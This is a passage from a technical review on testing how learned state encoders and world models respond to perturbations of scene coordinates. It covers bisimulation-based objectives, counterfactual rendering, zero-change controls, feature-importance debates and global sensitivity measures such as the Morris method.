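where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The first term asks whether the states differ in what the agent can do now. The second asks the same about the states that follow, averaged over all actions with equal weight, whereas the reward version takes the worst case. A second, multi-step encoder φ learns to make ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖₁ equal to this distance. Because φ has to be trained on distances that depend on φ itself, a learned model predicts the next latent vectors, and a slowly updated copy of φ supplies the targets.

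The grid used for the perturbation maps contains 20 randomly placed obstacles, each two squares wide. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if an obstacle or the edge blocks the way. Even the one-step encoder must therefore represent some obstacles. If the agent has not moved, the action must have been towards a blocked square, and only the neighbouring squares show which directions were blocked. Obstacles further away give no information about the latest action.

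For the multi-step encoder, moves in the grid have certain outcomes, so the formula can be written out as a sum over future steps:

d(s, s′) = (1 − c)·Σₜ cᵗ·E[ ‖ψ(sₜ) − ψ(s′ₜ)‖₁ ]

sₜ and s′ₜ are the states reached after the same t random moves. Rudolph and colleagues do not give this form, but it follows from theirs. If an obstacle is four squares to the right of the agent, with nothing in between, the agent must make three moves to stand next to it, so the first three terms of the sum (t = 0, 1 and 2) are zero. The term for t = 3 has weight c³, and the chance that three random moves all go to the right is 1 in 64. Sensitivity should therefore fade with distance, both because later terms are discounted and because random moves are less likely to reach a distant obstacle.

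The perturbation maps from the previous section match this derivation. They show the expected contrast between the two encoders and a wider sensitive region at higher c. For the four values of c that the researchers tried, the table gives the weight on a difference three or six moves ahead, relative to an immediate one.

| c | Three moves ahead | Six moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
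| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A separate test changed many obstacles at once. Rearranging obstacles near the agent produced a wide range of latent shifts, while rearranging only the distant ones changed the latent state little. This test is useful because an encoder might respond weakly to each distant obstacle but strongly to all of them together.

The formula's sharpest prediction is for the corridor and the maze. If walls prevent the agent from ever standing next to a square, every term in the sum for that square is zero, however large c is. The measured maps fit this closely, but the researchers checked the fit only by eye. Reporting a number, such as the share of the total shift that comes from reachable squares, would make encoders easier to compare.

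A theorem covers the general case. It says that the representation contains no information about features that the agent cannot influence and that do not influence anything the agent controls. The theorem assumes that:

- the recorded actions are uniformly random and do not depend on the state;
- ψ keeps the least information about the state that still predicts actions as well as the full state does;
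- the state splits into a controllable part x and an uncontrollable part u, and each evolves independently of the other;
- φ matches the metric exactly.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, P(a|s, s′) = P(s′|s, a)·P(a|s) / P(s′|s), where s′ is now the state that follows s. Because the two parts evolve independently, the factor P(u′|u) cancels from the numerator and denominator. P(a|s) is constant because the actions are random. The remaining terms depend only on x, so a minimal ψ does not need to keep u. Two states that differ only in u therefore have a one-step distance of zero. Their successors also differ only in u, so the distance stays zero at every later step.

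The assumptions exclude some things that the agent can't control. An obstacle that the agent can reach is not part of u even though the agent can't move it, because it affects where the agent can go. If the recordings came from a driver who stops at red lights, the colour of the light would help predict the action, so the first assumption would fail. The theorem identifies which shifts must be zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps everything controllable.

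In an example of the second problem from Rudolph and colleagues, a corner of the screen displays the agent's last action. The one-step encoder can predict actions perfectly from the display alone, so it may ignore the agent's position. Perturbing the display would then shift the representation a lot, while perturbing the agent's position would shift it little or not at all, even though the encoder satisfied its objective.

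The goal's position causes a different failure. The agent can't control it, so under the objective, moving the goal should not shift the representation. But any task with a movable goal needs the representation to respond. The researchers avoided this conflict by fixing the goal at the centre of the image and letting the encoder keep changing once the agent began learning from rewards.

The multi-step encoder mainly helped agents learn faster. Average final scores with the multi-step and one-step encoders were −14.3 and −12.6 in the grid, −30.8 and −29.7 in a continuous maze, and 0.775 and 0.772 in Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real homes. Higher scores are better, and the differences are within the reported uncertainty. Since the encoders kept changing during the second stage of training, their final sensitivities may have been more alike than they appear in the maps. The advantage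 in learning speed grew when the researchers put video clips behind the continuous maze. They expect little benefit in tasks that don't require looking ahead, such as simulated walking.

### Test beds with known irrelevant variables

An experimenter can also add a variable that is irrelevant by construction and check whether the trained encoder ignores it. This test shows how far the encoder falls short of the ideal its objective describes.

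Luo and colleagues did this with 370 combinations of control task and noise. Exact bisimulation guarantees a distance of zero when only the noise differs, but it is too hard to compute, so practical methods approximate it. Many compare states only under the agent's current policy. If that policy reacts to the noise, two states that differ only in noise can lead to different actions and rewards, so the distance between them is no longer zero. Another common variant, MICo, can assign a positive distance even between a state and itself.

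To measure the result they defined a denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average latent distance between two observations of the same task-relevant state with different noise. Neg is the average latent distance between unrelated observations. An ideal encoder scores 1, and an encoder whose latent changes as much with noise as with a different scene scores 0. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 9, the factor is 0.8.

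In six of the tasks, the researchers trained separate encoders on data collected by the same kind of agent, so that differences in behaviour would not affect the comparison. Encoders trained only to match a bisimulation-type metric removed some noise, but they removed fewer distractions than encoders trained to predict their own next representation. Adding the metric to that prediction objective generally did not improve the results. An expected result of zero, based on bisimulation theory, is therefore useful as a standard for judging a trained encoder but is a poor prediction of what the test will find.

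The kind of noise also affects how hard the test is. Greyscale video backgrounds, which many earlier studies used, were not much harder for some agents than a plain background, so ignoring them is a fairly easy test to pass. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest image condition. In another condition, the researchers applied a random matrix to the state and noise together, so that every number in the observation mixed the two. Changing one entry of such an observation would alter relevant and irrelevant quantities at once, so the experimenter has to change the underlying variable and recompute the observation.

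Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, used a much smaller world, where they could compute the bisimulation metric exactly. An agent on a 3-by-3 grid can go forward or rotate, and earns a reward for reaching the centre. Its observation includes an extra number that takes one of five random values and affects nothing. The researchers treated the coarsest Markov state representation as ideal, because it makes only the distinctions needed to predict rewards and next states. They defined it as a representation whose latent distances have a correlation of exactly 1 with the bisimulation metric.

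Deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate Q-values, never reached the coarsest Markov representation. Their hidden layers moved towards it early in training but later grouped states by Q-value instead. Both kinds of grouping ignore the extra number, so finding no shift when that number is perturbed doesn't show which one a network has learned. However, they space the relevant states differently. In an ideal Q-value grouping, states with different best actions are on average 1.9 times as far apart as states with the same best action (0.333 against 0.175). In the coarsest Markov representation, the two averages are almost equal (0.144 and 0.141). The expected ratio between the shifts for two relevant coordinates therefore depends on which ideal the experimenter assumes.

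The range of the extra number also made a difference. Large networks ignored it least during training when its values ran from 0 to 4, and more when they ran from 0 to 1. In one small network, an additional training loss based on the metric raised the final correlation from 0.11 to 0.98. Networks trained with this loss usually chose better actions than ordinary networks when the extra number took new values. But when the values came from a range hundreds of times wider than in training, they could do worse, because their slight remaining sensitivity to the number produced a large shift. A near-zero result therefore holds only for the range of changes that the experimenter tested.

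Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, added 40 irrelevant inputs to 12 simulated control tasks. Twenty were random noise, and the other twenty were fixed mixtures of the agent's own action values. The agent can control the mixtures, but they are useless for the task. They closely resemble the displayed last action in Rudolph and colleagues' example, so an encoder trained by inverse dynamics should respond strongly to them, whereas an encoder that keeps only task-relevant information should not. Perturbing both groups would show whether an encoder responds to what is relevant to the task or merely to what the agent controls.

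Their method multiplies each input by a learned weight between 0 and 1 and trains the weights on the reinforcement learning objective alone. On a reaching task, all but two weights settled near 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the weights remained spread out, although the relevant inputs still ranked higher. The weights are only a rough guide to sensitivity, because later layers can amplify an input that a small weight has reduced.

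Senapati and Hanna also explain why an encoder may respond to an irrelevant input early in training and stop later. They consider a linear model that has to learn y = m·x + c but also receives a random number D between 0 and 1. Because D averages one half, it can temporarily stand in for part of the constant c. If all the weights start at zero, the first update gives D a weight proportional to c/2, even though the correct weight is zero. Their equations imply that, for small update steps, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without D, even with unlimited data. An experimenter who finds an unexpected shift for an irrelevant coordinate should therefore repeat the test later in training before attributing the shift to the training objective.

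## Making realistic perturbations

Moving a block usually changes several numbers in an observation. In FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a block across a table, the observation has 25 numbers. Farama Foundation's *Push*, the task's documentation page, lists three for the gripper's position, three for the block's position and three for the difference, which is the block's position minus the gripper's. If an experimenter adds 5 cm only to the block's x position, the difference no longer matches the two positions, and no real scene could produce that observation. To move the block realistically, the experimenter also has to add 5 cm to the x difference. To move the gripper instead, the experimenter has to add 5 cm to its x position and subtract 5 cm from the x difference.

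The safest procedure is to choose a set of independent quantities, change one of them and recompute everything that depends on it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) treats a world with two moving objects this way. The state consists of a two-dimensional position and velocity for each object, eight numbers in total. Relative position, distance and contact follow from those eight, so they aren't separate coordinates. Similarly, if an observation describes a rigid block by several points on it, all the points have to move together.

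An edit that produces an impossible observation can still help identify which entries an encoder reads. Suppose an encoder for FetchPush reads only the entries for the block's position relative to the gripper. Changing only the block's absolute position doesn't shift the latent state, but moving the block and updating the relative position to match shifts it a lot. Only the second test measures the encoder's sensitivity to the block's position.

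Velocities need particular care because they may be computed from positions. UniROS's *UR5e — Push* documents a similar task in which the software computes the cube's velocity by dividing the change in its position between readings by the time between them. If an experimenter moves a resting cube 5 cm between two readings 0.1 seconds apart, the computed velocity is 0.5 m/s. Shifting the stored previous position by the same 5 cm prevents this.

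### Redrawing the scene

If the observation is an image, the experimenter can change the coordinate in the simulator and render the scene again, producing a counterfactual render. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) explain in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* why this is better than editing pixels. A game draws its image from its hidden state by a fixed process, and the agent acts on that image. Changing the state leaves this process intact, but blurring or painting over part of the image bypasses it and can produce pictures that the game would never draw.

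They used this method to check a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Heat maps of what influenced an agent's choices highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways and redrew the scene, the highlighting weakened as the gap moved left and strengthened as it moved right, so it depended on where the gap was, not just on there being a gap.

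Atrey and colleagues also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally alter other relevant aspects of the scene. For example, moving a block can hide part of the gripper or bring the two into contact, and the latent shift then includes the encoder's response to those changes.

In the code for one version of Push-T, rbalestr-lab's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.envs.pusht*, the function that sets the state writes the agent's and block's positions directly and doesn't run the physics afterwards. The image therefore shows exactly the requested positions, even if the agent and block overlap. Running the physics could separate them, but this would move the block away from its requested position, so it is better to check for overlaps and leave those scenes out.

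Even perturbing a block's angle requires choosing a point to rotate it about. In the same code, the block's position coordinate is the middle of the crossbar's outer edge, and its centre of gravity lies 45 units away along the stem. Changing only the angle rotates the block about the edge point, so a 45° turn moves the centre of gravity by 2 · 45 · sin(22.5°), or about 34 units, in a scene 512 units wide. Rotating the block about its centre of gravity would instead change the position coordinate. Either choice is reasonable, but they can produce different latent shifts, so the experimenter should state which one they used.

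The simulator's state includes the agent's velocity, but a single image doesn't show it. Changing the velocity and redrawing produces an identical image, so the latent shift is zero whatever the encoder has learned.

### The size of the change and its physical limits

A perturbation must be large enough to change the image. The Push-T code shrinks its 512-unit scene to 224 pixels, so one pixel covers about 2.3 units, and a move much smaller than that may change few pixels or none. A very large perturbation often violates a constraint or measures something other than the encoder's local response. Testing several sizes shows whether the conclusion depends on the size chosen.

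The task's tolerance for success is a useful scale for choosing the size of a perturbation. *Spoofing the Latent State* uses changes of twice that tolerance in three of its four environments. On Push-T, this means moving the block 17.5 pixels. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose, twice the tolerance would be only 0.1 radians, which is barely visible, so the paper uses 0.4 radians instead.

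Each perturbed scene also has to be physically possible. A joint near its limit can turn in only one direction, and a block next to the gripper can't move into it. In Cube, an environment where an arm moves a cube, shifting the cube while the gripper holds it would leave the cube hanging in mid-air. For its example pictures, *Spoofing the Latent State* considers only the 10 of 16 candidate frames in which the cube rests on the table.

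However, leaving out impossible scenes introduces a bias. If the experimenter drops every scene in which the block would collide with the gripper, the remaining scenes contain less contact than the original recordings. Contact is important in a pushing task, and the encoder may respond differently when the two touch. The experimenter should report how many scenes they dropped and use the same remaining scenes for every coordinate. Otherwise, a difference between the block's and gripper's shifts might come from the scenes rather than the encoder.

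### Stacked frames and memory

Some encoders receive several consecutive images so they can detect motion. Perturbing only the newest image changes both an object's position and its apparent velocity. The table shows the x position, in pixels, of a block that moves right by 2 pixels per frame.

| Perturbation | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
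| Move the block 10 pixels in every frame | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| Move it 10 pixels in the last frame only | 44 | 46 | 48 | 60 |
| Raise its speed by 1 pixel per frame, same final position | 41 | 44 | 47 | 50 |

To test whether the representation depends on the block's position, the experimenter should move the block in every frame. Moving it in only the last frame makes it jump 12 pixels in one step, and an encoder that tracks velocity may respond strongly to the jump.

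Even a perturbation applied consistently across frames can break the link between cause and effect. If the gripper was pushing the block, displacing the block in every frame may leave it sliding with nothing pushing it. The experimenter can restart the simulation from an earlier altered state and let the physics produce the frames, but then other coordinates will also change. Networks with memory are even harder to test, because their output depends on the whole history. Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work poorly for repeated interventions on such agents.

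### Whether an off-distribution shift means anything

A scene can obey the laws of physics and still be unlike anything in the training data. If the gripper held the block in every recording, a scene with the block 20 cm from the gripper is off-distribution. The main objection to perturbation tests is that the latent shift for such a scene shows how the encoder extrapolates and is weak evidence of what it learned.

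A common way to rank a model's inputs is to shuffle one input's values among the examples and measure how much the model's error grows. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, object that when two inputs are strongly correlated, shuffling one creates combinations that rarely or never occur in the data.

In the paper's first version (2019), the researchers simulated a target equal to x₁ plus noise, with a second input x₂ that was correlated with x₁ but had no effect of its own. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, made x₂ look more important than it was. The researchers also trained 100 small neural networks on such data. The networks' predictions varied much more far from the data than near it, and this variation could make an input look important.

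The paper recommends replacing an input's value with a draw from that input's distribution given the other inputs, or retraining the model without the input. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) returned to one of these test cases and found that restricted permutation gave results close to the known truth, but unrestricted permutation did not when the inputs were correlated.

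In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that when the input to a single trained model is perturbed, the perturbation must have caused any change in the output, because nothing else changed. They object that people expect such a test to reveal what the model learned from data, when outputs on out-of-distribution inputs depend heavily on the random starting weights and other training choices.

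One example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model never learned how to respond to the placeholder, so the measured importance is partly arbitrary.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the effect of one input should be measured by intervention, which means setting it to a new value without changing the other inputs in response. They reason that a model's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding quantities in the world. Conditioning, which means looking only at cases where the input happened to have that value, also includes the effects of any inputs correlated with it.

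Their simplest example has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ that ignores the second. The average output is ½. Suppose both inputs are 1. Learning only that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs, averages these contributions over both orders, so x₂ gets (½ + 0)/2 = ¼, half of the total credit. If the contributions are computed by intervening on the inputs instead, x₂ gets zero credit.

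The same situation can also support the objection. Suppose the gripper's position, a, equaled the block's position, b, in every training scene. The four encoders in the table would then be indistinguishable on the training data.

| Encoder output | Output when a = b = t | Shift when b alone moves by 1 | Shift when both move by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | t | 0 | 1 |
| b | t | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | t | 0.5 | 1 |
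| a + 5(b − a) | t | 5 | 1 |

Intervening on b correctly shows that the first encoder ignores it and the last is very sensitive to it. But the encoders fit the training data equally well, so the starting weights or the network's design must have determined which one training produced. A shift of 5 therefore measures that particular encoder's sensitivity to b, but isn't evidence that the encoder learned this sensitivity from the data.

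Janzing and colleagues therefore have the better argument about sensitivity, which means how a given encoder responds. That response matters in practice if the agent will encounter scenes in which the two positions differ, as the robots in LIBERO-PRO did when researchers moved the target object. Hooker and Hase's objection applies when someone explains the result by the training data or objective, or expects a newly trained encoder to behave the same way.

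To help distinguish these cases, the experimenter can repeat the test on encoders trained from different random seeds. If the shifts for b vary widely across seeds while the joint shifts agree, extrapolation is the likely reason. The experimenter can also use the true coordinates to compare each perturbed scene with the recorded scenes, and report results separately for scenes inside and outside the training range.

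As a remedy, Hase and colleagues include altered inputs in training. For their text models, this reduced accuracy on ordinary test data by only 0.7 points on average and raised it on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. However, an encoder retrained this way is a different encoder, so its sensitivities don't establish what the original is sensitive to.

### The zero-change control

The argument for intervention assumes that the experimenter changed only the intended coordinate, but redrawing a frame can break this assumption. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar and colleagues took recorded frames from LeWM's four environments, redrew the same states with their own renderer and encoded both versions. They compared the latent distance between the two versions with the distance for a real change of state. The table gives median squared latent distances for 50 goal frames in each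 environment.

| Environment | Same state, redrawn | Changed state | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.34 | 278 | Block moved 17.5 pixels |
| Two-Room | below 0.0001 | 390 | Agent moved 32 pixels |
| Cube | 0.005 | 222 | Cube moved 8 cm |
| Reacher | 223 | 193 | Arm turned 0.4 radians |

On Reacher, redrawing an unchanged scene moved the representation further than a real arm movement did, because the renderer drew the floor's checkerboard in a slightly different place than it appeared in the recordings. Anyone who compared a recorded frame with a redrawn one would have attributed much of the floor's effect to the arm.

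The artefact also affected planning. Replacing the recorded goal image with a redrawn picture of the same goal lowered LeWM's success on Reacher from 56.0% to 27.3% in one version of the evaluation and 30.0% in another. On Push-T, where the redrawn image was almost equivalent to the recorded one, success was 87.0% with the recorded goal and 85.3% with the redrawn goal.

The drop on Reacher also suggests that subtracting the artefact would not work. If the displaced floor had moved the goal vector at right angles to every change the arm can cause, it would have added the same amount to every possible outcome's squared distance from the goal, leaving the planner's ranking and success unchanged. Success roughly halved, so the floor's effect probably overlapped with the directions that encode the arm.

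The rule that follows is to measure a zero-change control every time. Before changing any coordinate, redraw the scene as it is and compute

control = ‖φ(redrawn image of s) − φ(recorded image of s)‖

on the same scenes and in the same units as the latent shifts. If the experimenter compares recorded images with redrawn ones, the control also limits the error. By the triangle inequality, the measured distance can differ from the shift between two redrawn images by at most the control. On Push-T the typical control is √0.34, or about 0.6, which hardly matters for a block movement that shifts the representation by √278, or 16.7. On Reacher it is 14.9, while the arm movement's own shift is 13.9, so the comparison is worthless.

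A control that is negligible for a large change may still be too big for a small one. Moving the Push-T agent by one pixel shifts the representation by only 0.28 on average, about half the control. A test of such a small change has to compare two redrawn images, so that both contain the same artefact. But if the artefact is large, both images may be off-distribution, and the encoder's response may not carry over to real frames. On Reacher, it would be better to correct the floor first.

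Bhosikar and colleagues instead used real frames from the same Reacher episode that showed the arm in a different position. These frames contain no redrawing error, but suitable ones are rare in more complicated scenes. If five other coordinates vary independently, and each has to fall within a range that covers a twentieth of the recordings, only about one frame in 3.2 million will match. The experimenter will usually have to accept approximate matches and report the remaining differences.

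Where there is no simulator, a learned image model can make the change, but it needs more checking. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tests. Composition checks that setting a variable to the value it already has leaves the image unchanged. The paper suggests repeating this operation several times to show how the model damages the image. Effectiveness uses a separate program or network to check that the edited variable has the requested value. Reversibility changes the variable and then changes it back, which should recover the original image if the image-forming process is invertible. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same three tests when the true counterfactual image is unavailable.

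Many learned image models start from random noise, so two pictures of the same scene can differ by chance. *FORCE* (2026) uses the same starting noise for the edited and unedited pictures, so any difference between them comes from the predicted object positions. For a latent-shift test, the experimenter could also generate the unedited scene several times with different noise and encode each picture. The spread of the resulting vectors measures how much the image model's randomness alone changes the encoder's output.

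## Measuring the shift and comparing coordinates

Once the zero-change control is small enough, each scene gives one latent shift for every coordinate and size of change. To support a claim like "this encoder is more sensitive to the block than to the gripper", the experimenter has to decide how to average thousands of these shifts and what counts as an equal change in two different coordinates, and either decision can reverse the ranking.

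### Measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure is the mean latent shift over the sampled scenes, for a change of size δ in coordinate j:

Mⱼ(δ) = E_s[ ‖φ(s + δeⱼ) − φ(s)‖ ]

Shifting a coordinate by a fixed amount suits questions about a particular change, such as how far the representation moves if the block is nudged by 10 cm. Half of the shifts should go in each direction, because an encoder may respond more when the block moves towards the gripper than when it moves away.

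Dividing the shift by the size of the change gives a rate, Mⱼ(δ)/|δ|, in latent units per metre or per radian. Rates can be used to compare tests with different sizes of change, but only where the shift is proportional to the change. If moving the block 5 cm shifts the vector by 1.0 and moving it 20 cm shifts it by 1.2, the rates are 20 and 6 per metre. Each rate is correct for the distance tested, but neither fully describes how the encoder responds to the block's position.

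For a smooth encoder, the rate in each scene approaches a fixed limit as δ shrinks. The encoder's Jacobian J is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row for each entry of the latent vector and one column for each coordinate. For a small change,

φ(s + δeⱼ) ≈ φ(s) + δ·Jⱼ(s), where Jⱼ = ∂φ/∂sⱼ

The shift is therefore about |δ|·‖Jⱼ(s)‖, and the length of column j is the local sensitivity to coordinate j. Moving coordinates i and j both by δ shifts the vector by about |δ|·‖Jᵢ + Jⱼ‖.

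Machine-learning software automatically computes derivatives with respect to the encoder's input. If the input is an image, these are derivatives with respect to pixels. To get the column for the block's position, the experimenter also needs to know how each pixel changes as the block moves, and most simulators don't provide that. Experimenters usually move the block by a pixel or two instead.

A slope also doesn't measure how much a feature can change in total. The feature 0.01·sin(1000·o), where o is an object's position in metres, has a slope of up to 10 per metre but can never move by more than 0.02. A feature that switches from 0 to 1 when the gripper touches the block has zero slope at almost every position, yet it can shift the vector a long way. The Jacobian is therefore the right measure for small corrections around a given scene but a poor one for large displacements.

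None of these measures can compare two encoders directly, because an encoder that multiplies all its outputs by ten looks ten times as sensitive to everything. Dividing by a reference distance removes the scale:

relative shift = Mⱼ(δ) / D, where D is the average of ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ over unrelated scenes s and s′

Suppose one encoder shifts by 0.5 when the block moves and places unrelated scenes 1 apart, while another shifts by 3 and places them 20 apart. The relative shifts are 50% and 15%, so the first encoder gives the block's move more weight. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses a different reference distance and finds that irrelevant changes in Push-T images move a frozen encoder's representation 3.16 times as far as one time step of the simulated physics does. That ratio is easy to interpret for a model that predicts one step at a time, but it would fall if each step covered more time.

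The most informative result is the full dose-response curve of Mⱼ(δ) against δ. It shows whether the response is proportional to δ, levels off or turns back towards zero. *Spoofing the Latent State* reports that LeWM's response levels off for block movements. For six coordinates, eight perturbation sizes and 1,000 scenes, the curves require 48,000 encodings, plus 1,000 for the unperturbed scenes.

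### What counts as an equal change

An invented encoder shows how much the comparison between coordinates depends on scaling. It outputs (a, 3o, 0.5t) for robot position a, object position o and joint angle t. Its Jacobian is the same in every scene, with columns of length 1, 3 and 0.5, so averaging over scenes doesn't change these lengths. The table also gives each coordinate's standard deviation in the recorded data and the tolerance within which it counts as correct for the task.

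| Coordinate | Shift per metre or radian | Standard deviation | Shift per standard deviation | Tolerance | Shift per tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot position | 1 | 1 m | 1.0 | 5 cm | 0.05 |
| Object position | 3 | 0.1 m | 0.3 | 5 cm | 0.15 |
| Joint angle | 0.5 | 0.4 rad | 0.2 | 0.1 rad | 0.05 |

Whether the encoder is more sensitive to the object or to the robot depends on the unit of perturbation. It is three times as sensitive to the object as to the robot per metre, and also more sensitive to the object per tolerance. Per standard deviation, however, it is more than three times as sensitive to the robot as to the object.

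Scaling by unit shows how the encoder responds when two things move the same distance, and it doesn't depend on any data set or task. It can't rank the joint against the two positions, because measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians would change the joint's value from 0.5 to about 0.009.

Scaling by standard deviation shows which coordinate accounts for most of the distance between scenes in the recordings. If the coordinates vary independently, the mean squared distance between two random scenes for this linear encoder is

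2·Σⱼ (‖Jⱼ‖·σⱼ)² = 2·(1.00 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 2.26

and the robot's position contributes 88% of it. A search for the most similar recorded scene would mostly return scenes in which the robot is in a similar place. (Metric leverage, which concerns latent directions instead of coordinates, applies the same idea.) The result belongs to the data as much as to the encoder. In recordings where the robot's position had a standard deviation of only 10 cm, its figure would drop from 1.0 to 0.1 without any change to the encoder.

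Scaling by tolerance is the most relevant to a planner that is close to its goal. Here a 5 cm error in the object's position adds as much latent distance as a 15 cm error in the robot's, so a planner that minimises the distance will give up a fair amount of accuracy in the robot's position to correct the object's. If the planner uses squared distance, as LeWM does, a 5 cm error in the object's position counts nine times as much as the same error in the robot's, instead of three times. A ratio therefore means little unless the experimenter says whether it is squared.

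Many tasks set a tolerance for the object but none for the arm. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) handles this with an "exchange rate". The rate's numerator is the distance that results when the robot's hand alone moves 5 cm, and its denominator is the distance that results when the object alone misses its target by the task's success threshold. A value above 1 means that correcting a small hand error reduces the distance more than finishing the task does. The paper reports the rate for nine object tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks, with 30 placements of hand and object in each.

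For JEPA-WM, a world model built on the frozen image encoder DINOv2, the rate ranged from 2.6 to 14. The general-purpose image and video encoders DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 had rates of roughly 2 to 14. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, was neutral on one task, with a rate of 1.0, and ranged from 1.9 to 16 on the others. Yet a linear probe on the same DINOv2 features located the object to within 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, so the features contained the object's position but with little weight.

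These rates depend on the choice of a 5 cm move. If distance grows in proportion to the hand's movement, a 2.5 cm move would halve every rate, or quarter it if the rates compare squared distances. That would bring the lowest rates close to 1 or below it, but not the highest. The rates also aren't enough to tell whether planning will work. With JEPA-WM's usual goal image, the planner solved none of 72 object episodes, even though it tried out its plans in an exact copy of the simulator. It solved 65 with the same distance measure when the goal image came from 20 steps ahead in a successful demonstration. Matching a nearby arm pose from the demonstration usually moved the object as well.

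### Three ways an average can mislead

Real encoders respond differently in different scenes, so the experimenter has to average over scenes, and the average can hide important variation. Suppose an encoder's only output is a·o, where a is the robot's position and o is the object's. Its sensitivity to the object's position is |a|, which is 1 when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. If a is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean sensitivity is 0.5. Someone who saw only this mean could conclude that the encoder responds moderately everywhere, even though it barely responds to the object when the robot is near the origin. Plotting the shift against the other coordinates shows this variation.

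The size of the change can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an encoder represents position o, in metres, with two outputs that repeat every 20 cm, cos(2πo/0.2) and sin(2πo/0.2). A move of δ metres shifts the output vector by 2·|sin(πδ/0.2)|, so a 20 cm move produces no shift.

| Move | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shift | 0.31 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0 |

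An experimenter who tested only a 20 cm shift would conclude that the encoder ignores the object. The same pattern is correct for a joint that can rotate fully, since a full turn restores the original scene, but it is a fault for a position because two different scenes have the same vector.

The order of operations matters too. Let an encoder output |o|, the object's distance from the centre line. Moving the object 5 cm to the right raises the output by 0.05 if the object starts well to the right of the line, and lowers it by 0.05 if it starts well to the left. With equal numbers of scenes on each side, averaging the changes and then taking the length gives zero. Taking the length in each scene and then averaging gives 0.05, which is the correct mean shift. In general,

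‖E[Δ]‖ ≤ E[‖Δ‖], where Δ = φ(s + δeⱼ) − φ(s)

The averaged vector is still useful as a second measurement. Its length divided by the mean length of the individual shifts is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently perturbing the coordinate moves the representation in one direction.

### Elementary effects and Sobol indices

Engineers have long faced the same problem with simulators that have many inputs, and two of their established methods for finding interactions like the one in a·o are particularly useful here. Both treat the encoder as a function G of d coordinates, usually rescaled so that each runs from 0 to 1 across its range. This adds another scaling, so the results depend on the range the experimenter picks.

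The Morris method uses elementary effects:

EEⱼ(x) = [ G(x + Δeⱼ) − G(x) ] / Δ

An elementary effect is the change in output divided by the size of the step in one coordinate. The method starts from a random point and changes one coordinate after another to get one effect for each, then repeats this from new starting points. With R starting points and d coordinates, this takes R(d + 1) evaluations, as Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) explain in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. *The Uranie platform* (2018) says that 5 to 10 repetitions are usual, which is only 35 to 70 encodings for six coordinates.

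Morris proposed summarising the effects by their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Effects of opposite sign cancel in μ, so Campolongo and colleagues later added μ*, the mean of the absolute values, as *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) recounts. Together these measures sort coordinates into three groups, which *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes as negligible, linear without interactions, and non-linear or interacting. For a·o, with both positions spread evenly between −1 and 1 and left in their original units, the effect of o is a, so μ = 0, μ* = 0.5 and σ = 0.58. The large μ* shows that the object matters, and the large σ shows that its effect varies from scene to scene.

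A latent vector has many outputs, so the experimenter must combine the effects on them. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) first takes the length of each effect vector, which makes μ and μ* identical. This prevents cancellation but loses direction. For the encoder that outputs |o|, every effect has length 1 unless the step crosses the centre line, so σ is close to zero and the encoder looks linear. A better measure of spread uses the vectors themselves and is the square root of E‖EEⱼ − E[EEⱼ]‖². For |o| this is about 1, which correctly indicates a non-linear effect.

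The Morris method is a screening tool. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) calls its information "only semi-quantitative" and notes its weakness with interactions. A large σ doesn't show which coordinates interact, or whether any do. Kucherenko and Iooss add that the usual steps are large compared with the range, so the method can miss effects on a much finer scale.

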